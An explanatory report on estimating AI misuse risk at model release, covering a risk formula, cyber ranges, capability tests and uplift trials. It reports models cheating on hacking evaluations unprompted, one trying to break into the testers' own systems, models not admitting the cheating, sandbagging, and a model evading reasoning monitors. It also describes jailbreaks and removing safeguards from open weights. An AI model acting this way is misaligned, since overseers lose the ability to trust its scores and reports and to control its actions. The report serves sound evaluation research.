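# Public evidence for estimating AI misuse risk at model release

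## What misuse risk means and how it is broken into parts

AI misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use an AI model to cause harm, such as by running scams, breaking into computer systems, making sexual images of real people without their consent, or getting help with a weapon. Developers of the most capable models test for some of these uses before release and publish part of the results, usually in a document called a system card. On release day, people outside the company have to use the system card and other public information to estimate what people could use the model for, who would do it, and how long the model's protections will hold.

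*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot establish that it is safe. That same month, the developer Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If nobody can show that the risk is zero, it is more useful to estimate how large it is, which requires breaking it into parts that can be estimated.

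*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. It also finds that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature" and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. So an outsider often has to list the possible harms as well as estimate them.

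### Basic terms

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI model by a person or group to cause harm, such as when a fraudster has a chatbot write phishing emails. It does not include harm the user did not intend, such as when a chatbot misinforms a student. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls misuse "malicious use."

*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes them as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. In practice, the term also covers account bans and rules about who gets access. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

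A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as by rewording a request it refused. A *universal jailbreak* works on a wide range of harmful requests, so a user does not need a new one for each question. Each tester decides how wide that range must be, so the term may mean different things in different system cards. Computer Weekly reported that the time the AI Security Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. *Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs play the attacker to find such weaknesses. For example, a developer might pay outside contractors to try to extract forbidden answers.

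*Uplift* is how much better an actor does with the model than with the tools already available. If novices with a chatbot finish a task more often than novices with only a search engine, the difference is the uplift. *Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. A model that only repeats what is in any encyclopedia adds almost none. An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run.

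### The decomposition

For one kind of harm and one kind of actor, the added harm per year is

Added harm per year = A × (P1 − P0) × H

Here A is the number of serious attempts in a year, P0 the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, P1 the chance that it succeeds with the model, and H the harm per success. Safeguards come in through P1:

P1 = P0 + b(t) × g

The term b(t) is the chance that an actor can get past the safeguards by time t, and g is the uplift the actor then gets, measured as an increase in the chance of success. Substituting the second line into the first gives A × b(t) × g × H. P0 does not appear in this product, but it is still needed to measure g, which is a difference from P0. P0 also limits how large g can be, because an actor who already succeeds most of the time has little room to improve.

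Because the terms multiply, a model that offers no uplift adds no risk even if its safeguards are weak, and a model that offers strong uplift adds little risk if its safeguards hold. Errors also multiply, so if A and b are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the result may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates misuse risk as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. It multiplies the expected number of attempts by the expected damage per success and the probability of success. That probability rises with the time an actor invests, so the paper averages it over how long actors are willing to keep trying. It calculates the risk once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is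 the assistant's contribution.

Their model represents safeguards as lost time. If an actor with an unprotected model makes Q useful requests per day, then r requests take r/Q days and give a certain chance of success. With safeguards, the actor reaches that same chance only after r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for all r requests. Some actors give up before then. This captures more than b(t) × g, which assumes an actor either gets past the safeguards or doesn't. Real actors can get some help from answers that no safeguard blocks, and can also spend weeks on a jailbreak to get information they could have found with a search engine. But the more detailed model needs full curves of success against time, which outsiders rarely have, and the two-term version at least shows which facts are missing.

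A more serious simplification is that A stays fixed. Clymer and colleagues assume a set number of attempts per year, each independent of the others. That is acceptable for rare and laborious crimes, but probably wrong for fraud, where a model that writes a thousand messages as easily as one mostly changes how many attempts people make. The short formula covers only the case in which a release changes nothing but the chance of success. If the release also changes the number of attempts or the harm of each success, the full expression is A1 × P1 × H1 − A0 × P0 × H0, where 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it.

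The symbols can't be given values until the actor is specified. Clymer and colleagues model a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Zhang argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes that they specify six attributes before testing, including technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, money and time horizon. A state laboratory and a lone amateur differ in A, P0, b and g, so an estimate for one does not apply to the other.

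### Why the chance of getting past safeguards changes after launch

Before launch, a limited group of testers attacks a model for a limited time, but after launch anyone with an account can try. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who find jailbreaks need not intend any harm, but may share them with unskilled actors who could never have found them on their own. For such an actor, b can jump in a day without any change in the model.

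It can also fall, because a developer that hosts its own model can retrain classifiers on newly reported jailbreaks, close accounts or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its defences every 24 hours. Harm lags behind changes in b because an actor still has to carry out the attempt. In Clymer and colleagues' illustrative simulation, risk crosses the developer's limit about three months after a universal jailbreak appears.

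When a model's weights are open, its developer has few ways to lower b after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall downloaded copies or make users adopt a fix, and that users can remove the safeguards by further training. For an actor who can do that training, or who can get a copy that someone else has altered, b starts near 1 and stays there.

### Which parts researchers can measure

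*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes one way to study these quantities. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is whether a system can do a given harmful thing at all, even once. The usual way to test it is red-teaming, which developers can do before release. The main weakness of red-teaming is that when testers fail to get a dangerous result, a better prompt or an added tool might still produce it. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. In the decomposition, a dangerous result shows that g could be above zero, but failing to get one does not show that g is zero.

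Performance is how well and how reliably the system does a task, and at what cost, compared with the alternatives. Researchers assess it with fixed sets of questions, experiments and models of the actor's costs. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. This is evidence about the quality of forged constituent mail, but not about whether anyone would send it. The comparison with existing tools matters just as much. In a June 2023 exercise at MIT, students got worrying biological information from a chatbot. The exercise caught the attention of policymakers, but it did not test what the students could have found with Google, so it provided no P0 and could not be used to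 estimate g. Goldstein and Sastry thought it premature to draw any conclusion about biosecurity from it.

Observed use covers whether people actually misuse models, who does so, in what form and how often. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, investigations by journalists and others, and incident databases. This is the only stage that bears directly on A, and it can correct mistaken guesses about who poses a threat. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was from criminals who used encryption to hide. However, much misuse goes undetected, and if the hidden cases differ from the visible ones, more data of the same kind may make the overall picture less accurate.

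Goldstein and Sastry deliberately leave mitigations out of their framework, so b has no stage of its own and needs separate evidence. Their method also reduces uncertainty only about harms someone has already thought to ask about.

### GPT-2 and learning by waiting

In 2019 OpenAI tried to learn about misuse by releasing GPT-2, a text generator, in stages. It published the weights of the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the pauses between releases gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI said in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan for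 the largest.

OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two larger models. OpenAI treated the small increase between the two larger models as a reason to release the largest. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse so far, but added that it could not be aware of all threats.

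Each pause between GPT-2 releases gave evidence about the model already out, but the decision was about the next one. The baseline also changed during the pauses as others built similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

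Later monitoring found much the same thing and had the same blind spot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-2's successor GPT-3, describes monitoring forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud. Discussion of misuse rose and fell with media coverage, experiments became rarer after the spring of 2019, and OpenAI found no successful deployments. State-backed groups do not usually discuss their operations in the open, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them, and the analysts saw no discernible change. GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to be worth a criminal's time, which means g was small. The GPT-3 paper warned that significant improvements in reliability could change this, and finding no successful misuse of a weak model for a year is very little evidence about the risk from a stronger one.

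Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The marginal-risk argument

By 2024 the dispute had moved from when to release weights to whether open weights increased the risk of misuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that analysts must show that an open model adds harm relative to closed models or older technology such as web search, not just that someone can do harm with it. Its framework has six steps: identify the threat and the actor, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, assess how easily defenders can respond, and state the uncertainties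 and assumptions. The paper applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. It said that those six studies could not by themselves demonstrate an increased risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

The results differed by harm. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people, because users could tune an open model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already documented victims. The judgment about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI agents that find previously unknown software flaws, and more frequent and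 detailed reports of attackers misusing AI.

In terms of the decomposition, the argument is that evaluators should estimate P1 − P0 rather than P1 alone. The logic is hard to fault, but choosing P0 is a problem. If each developer compares its model with the best one already available, every release may appear to add only a little risk, even though together the releases account for the whole increase since before any of the models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this criticism, and Zhang adds that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Kapoor and colleagues also note that the framework does not weigh risks against the benefits of openness or cover dangers that nobody has foreseen.

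### What each kind of evidence informs

Public evidence comes in several kinds, and each bears on only some of the symbols.

| Kind of evidence | Symbol | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | g | Whether the model can do tasks that an attempt requires |
| Trials with human users | g and P0 | How much better people do with the model than a comparison group without it |
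| Attacks on safeguards by testers | b at launch | The effort a breach takes for testers of known skill |
| The record after launch | b(t) | When someone first got past the safeguards, and how the developer responded |
| Open-weight and copied models | b and P0 | Whether actors can avoid the safeguards altogether, and what they could already do elsewhere |
| Company misuse reports | A | A minimum number of attempts, and the kinds of actor behind them |
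| Outside incident, crime and security data | A and H | How often certain harms occur and what they cost, usually without showing the model's part in them |
| Forecasts | A, P0, P1 and H | Expert judgement where measurements do not exist |

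## Capability tests before release

Capability tests measure whether a model can do the work that a harmful project would require, such as breaking into a network or planning a laboratory experiment. Developers run them before release, and some governments run their own. In the decomposition, these tests help estimate g, the uplift an actor gets once past the safeguards, so testers often switch the safeguards off. With the safeguards on, it would be hard to tell whether a low score meant that the model was unable to do the task or that it refused.

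Most capability tests don't involve human users, so their scores don't measure g. Getting from "the model can do this task" to "a person with this model is more likely to cause harm" requires a further inference, which can make the risk estimate too high or too low.

### How the tests work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has been testing leading models since November 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 of them and describes the main test designs.

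The simplest design is a set of questions with automatic grading. AISI wrote two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects like experiment design and laboratory technique. It also gave the questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports model scores relative to these baselines, so its finding that the best models beat biology experts by up to 60% means a top score of about 61%, or 1.6 times the experts' 38%.

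The expert baseline measures only how well experts did on the same questions. It is easy to confuse with P0, the chance of success without the model, which depends on what a would-be attacker could do with a search engine and plenty of time.

AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, because a model that can answer questions may still be unable to plan an experiment. Other language models grade each protocol from 1 to 10 for feasibility, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. Because this rubric could reward text that only looks competent, AISI checked the scores by verifying selected protocols in a laboratory. Protocol writing is closer to practical help than question answering is, but the test doesn't include a person trying to follow the instructions, so some researchers run trials with human users.

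The basic test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a short string of text in a computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it, so success is easy to check. AISI has 95 of these tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI sorts them into four levels by who could do them: a technical person with little security knowledge, an apprentice with one to three years in the field, a practitioner with three to ten, and an expert with at least ten.

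Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attack is a long chain of steps. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out the whole chain. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines. The model starts without any login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

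Completing a long chain of steps is much harder than completing each step alone. A model that did each of 32 steps with 95% reliability and could not retry would finish the chain only 19% of the time. To do better, it has to notice failures and find another way, which isolated tasks hardly test.

### AISI's trends up to early 2026

According to the December 2025 report, models passed the PhD baseline on biology questions in early 2024 and on laboratory troubleshooting in mid-2024, and wrote their first feasible protocols in late 2024. The report also found that the best models went from solving under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 to solving half of them. The first model to complete any expert-level hacking task appeared in 2025.

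Models did much worse when they had to combine the steps of a task. In a biological design exercise, they could find the data they needed online but struggled to assemble it correctly from start to finish. On one cyber range, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two.

To put hacking progress on a single scale, AISI uses a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. AISI estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It then fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

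h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

Here h0 is the horizon at the start, t the number of months since then, and d the doubling time. The December report estimated d at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its internal estimate to 4.7 months, as it explained that spring in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year with a doubling time of eight months, and 5.9-fold with 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then had horizons well above both curves.

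Other groups found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, a research non-profit that developed the method. A Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

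The agreement between these estimates supports the direction of the trend, but they share a method and therefore its weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. The pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the trend does not depend on one model's result. It could still be wrong if the long tasks suit AI models unusually well.

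### Results for the 2026 models

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview around its announcement in April 2026. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

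GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. The Decoder gives its expert-task score as 71.4%, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and reports that it completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10. The two expert-task figures for Mythos Preview, 73% and 68.6%, differ by more than the gap between the two models, so there is little point in ranking them. The range results are even noisier. If the runs are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. It makes more sense to read these results as showing that both models can sometimes complete the range and that the previous generation could not.

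By the end of the year AISI needed a harder range. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in, and it follows many of the practices that security professionals recommend. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

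| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none | no result |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | no result |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | none | no result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no result | no result | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | no result | no result | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | no result | no result | 12 of 12 |

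*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI observed both models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

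The cost of running a model determines who can afford to keep trying to misuse it. Clymer and colleagues modelled a novice with up to $30,000, enough for well over a hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost. The novice would first have to get past the safeguards.

Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model as of November 2026, does not yet have a result on this scale because AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models. AISI expects to test other developers' models later. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the earlier Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks, but this is weak, indirect evidence about Mythos 5.2.

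### How developers turn scores into risk levels

A developer has to decide what test scores mean for release. OpenAI does this with its Preparedness Framework, which assigns separate levels, such as "High" and "Critical", for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI judged that the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, fell short of Critical in cybersecurity because they could find software flaws and parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help.

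GPT-6 Astra crossed that threshold two months later. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development as well as at release, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for cybersecurity and remains High for biology and chemistry.

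Zero Energy is only one network, but OpenAI did not design it, so it offers a rare outside check on these ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical, failed every attempt, while both models that OpenAI had rated Critical succeeded every time. AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating.

In biology, it is harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic uses two, CB-1 and CB-2, and decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the evidence. Teams of experts worked on demanding research scenarios with the model's help, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in the 16 hours available without Mythos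 5.2. But no report from this or any earlier model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overrating small variations on existing work.

Some of these numbers suggest that the model reached the threshold, and others suggest that it did not. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but says the company should clarify "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". This objection is fair, because an outsider who reads that a model is below CB-2 learns what Anthropic decided but has no good way to tell how far below the threshold the model is. The time savings are also estimates by graders and participants, and no comparison group did the same task without the model.

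OpenAI's cards have a similar problem. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does at least show which evidence bears on which level, because it has separate biology tests for High and Critical. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that scores fell slightly from the previous model on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident of that.

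Even a well-founded rating provides information only about g in the formula, not about A or b. A "Critical" rating in effect means that g is large for some actors.

### Why scores can be too low

A model's score depends on the software around it. Testers use a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, use tools and keep track of a long task. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, changing its instructions, its tools and the way it handled long tasks. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computation that an unoptimised one needed. These gains required no change to the model itself, so anyone who builds a better scaffold after release can make the model better at hacking. The gains can be larger on other tasks. On a public software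 engineering benchmark in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic one.

Token budgets affect results just as much. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, and testers cap how many a model may use. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models across years, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. On the ranges it allows 100 million tokens, and the models it tested in the spring were still improving when they reached the limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that each tenfold increase in computing budget let models complete about the same number of extra steps, with no sign of levelling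 off.

A single score shows a model's performance at only one arbitrary amount of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is more informative here than most test reports because it plots performance against the amount of reasoning the model does. If the curve is still rising at its right-hand end, an actor with more money to spend on reasoning could get more out of the model.

The third possibility is that the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. AISI found that models can do this subtly when a tester instructs them to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. It found no model reasoning about underperforming, although in a few cases a model noticed the test and behaved differently. The search relied on what the models wrote down, so it would have missed a model that sandbagged without mentioning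 it in its written reasoning.

That gap has become more worrying since 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and is better in some experiments at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz wonders whether sandbagging caused the slight drop in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores. Nothing he cites shows that it did, and small drops between versions have more ordinary explanations. Still, a low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of safety for a model that often recognises tests than it was for the models of 2024.

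### Why scores can be too high

Most test networks have no active defenders. "The Last Ones" has no security staff or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Zero Energy test addresses some of these limits with stronger security controls and no planted route. It still had no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A security team might catch a model that takes a median of 15 hours to get through a network.

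Models also sometimes cheat on capability tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that all five models in its hacking tests tried to cheat in some runs, though no tester had prompted them to. AISI counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software instead of the target. Another AI model read the transcripts and flagged suspected cases. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

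When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability scores, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. But AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers have good reason to discount a success rate somewhat if the developer doesn't explain how it checked for cheating.

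Cheating on a hacking test is an unusual source of error, though, because the cheating may itself involve hacking. One AISI task was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its setup. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI believes it could have worked against less secure systems. A solution obtained this way would overstate the model's skill at the intended task, but it would also be evidence of a different and perhaps more worrying skill.

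Saturated tests, on which the best models score close to 100%, can be misread in another way. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest isolated tasks every time, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the cap. These results do not show mastery of hacking, because the tasks are self-contained puzzles that cover only some of what an attack involves. A perfect score is a lower bound on the model's ability on that type of task. It cannot be used to measure how much better the next model is, and it does not mean the model would do as well against defended networks.

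Some sceptics also argue, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release brought no catastrophe. This is decent evidence that a high score does not lead directly to disaster, but weak evidence about g. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so a lack of visible harm could reflect a low b, a low A or the time it takes to discover attacks.

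### Why the tested model may not be the released one

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. Testing this early can inform a release decision, but the developer may still change the model afterwards.

Test results can differ greatly between versions of the same model. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on both "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". There were few runs, so chance could explain part of the difference, but AISI took it as a sign that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. An outsider who looks up "Mythos Preview" may find results for either version, and needs to know which one people can use.

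Products can also differ in ways that capability tests do not capture. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A test with safeguards off gives one value of g for both, while b may be very different. In some hacking tests, AISI also gives models open internet access and switches off the developers' filters, a combination ordinary customers do not get. This is the right choice for estimating g, since an attacker who gets past the safeguards would have internet access too. But the resulting score describes what a customer could do only if b is close to 1.

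## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Capability tests leave out the person who would use the model. In an uplift trial, researchers give the model to some people but not others, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. The difference is the closest thing to a direct measurement of g.

### How a trial works

Researchers first decide whom to recruit, which determines the kind of actor the result applies to. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial on planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For the biology part, the researchers wanted people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They reasoned that someone with no training couldn't act on the model's advice,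 and that an expert wouldn't need it.

Researchers assign people at random, usually to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the model. If people chose for themselves, those who picked the AI might already be more skilled, and their skill would be mistaken for the model's effect. The control group also has to avoid AI, which takes some effort now that search engines show AI answers.

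Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a harmless task that needs similar skills, or ask for a written plan that nobody will carry out. Ideally, the graders don't know which volunteers used the model. If 30% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, the estimate of g for that task is 10 percentage points.

A model can give good answers without producing a large difference between the groups. In the Amazon trial, experts rated between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted work as expert-level, depending on the type of weapon. But the model improved people's plans enough to meet Amazon's criterion for only one of the four types.

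Not all studies called "uplift" trials use this design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a label for studies because the word specifies neither their design nor the quantity they estimate. Some of the uplift trials in system cards have no control group.

### Written tasks and the meaning of an odds ratio

AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

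This does not mean that they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, and converting back gives a probability of 0.52/1.52, or about 34%, not 47%. In general, for an odds ratio OR,

P1 = OR × P0 / (1 − P0 + OR × P0)

The same odds ratio can therefore mean very different amounts of uplift:

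| Success with internet alone | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 | 1.6 |

Since g is a difference in probabilities, converting an odds ratio into g requires the control group's success rate. With an illustrative baseline of 10%, AISI's interval corresponds to a success rate between 24% and 47% with AI.

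Odds ratios are also confused with ratios of accuracy in published work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. (This Zhang is not the author of the threat-actor paper.) The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of roughly 3.5. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the 4.16 figure as a ratio of accuracy.

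A gain of 12 percentage points is still large. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. AI failed to help on only one test, a long virology problem for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, which would mean that some of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right source faster. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this test, so it is weak evidence either way.

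The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, the models scored 61% alone, while novices using them scored 42%. This suggests that people with more practice could get more out of the same models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. With all three scores, an outsider could see how much of a model's ability the participants failed to use.

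### Laboratory work

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of hands-on work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

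The control group of 76 people could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without safety classifiers. The researchers provided a full laboratory but no protocols, and participants had to work out which materials they needed.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

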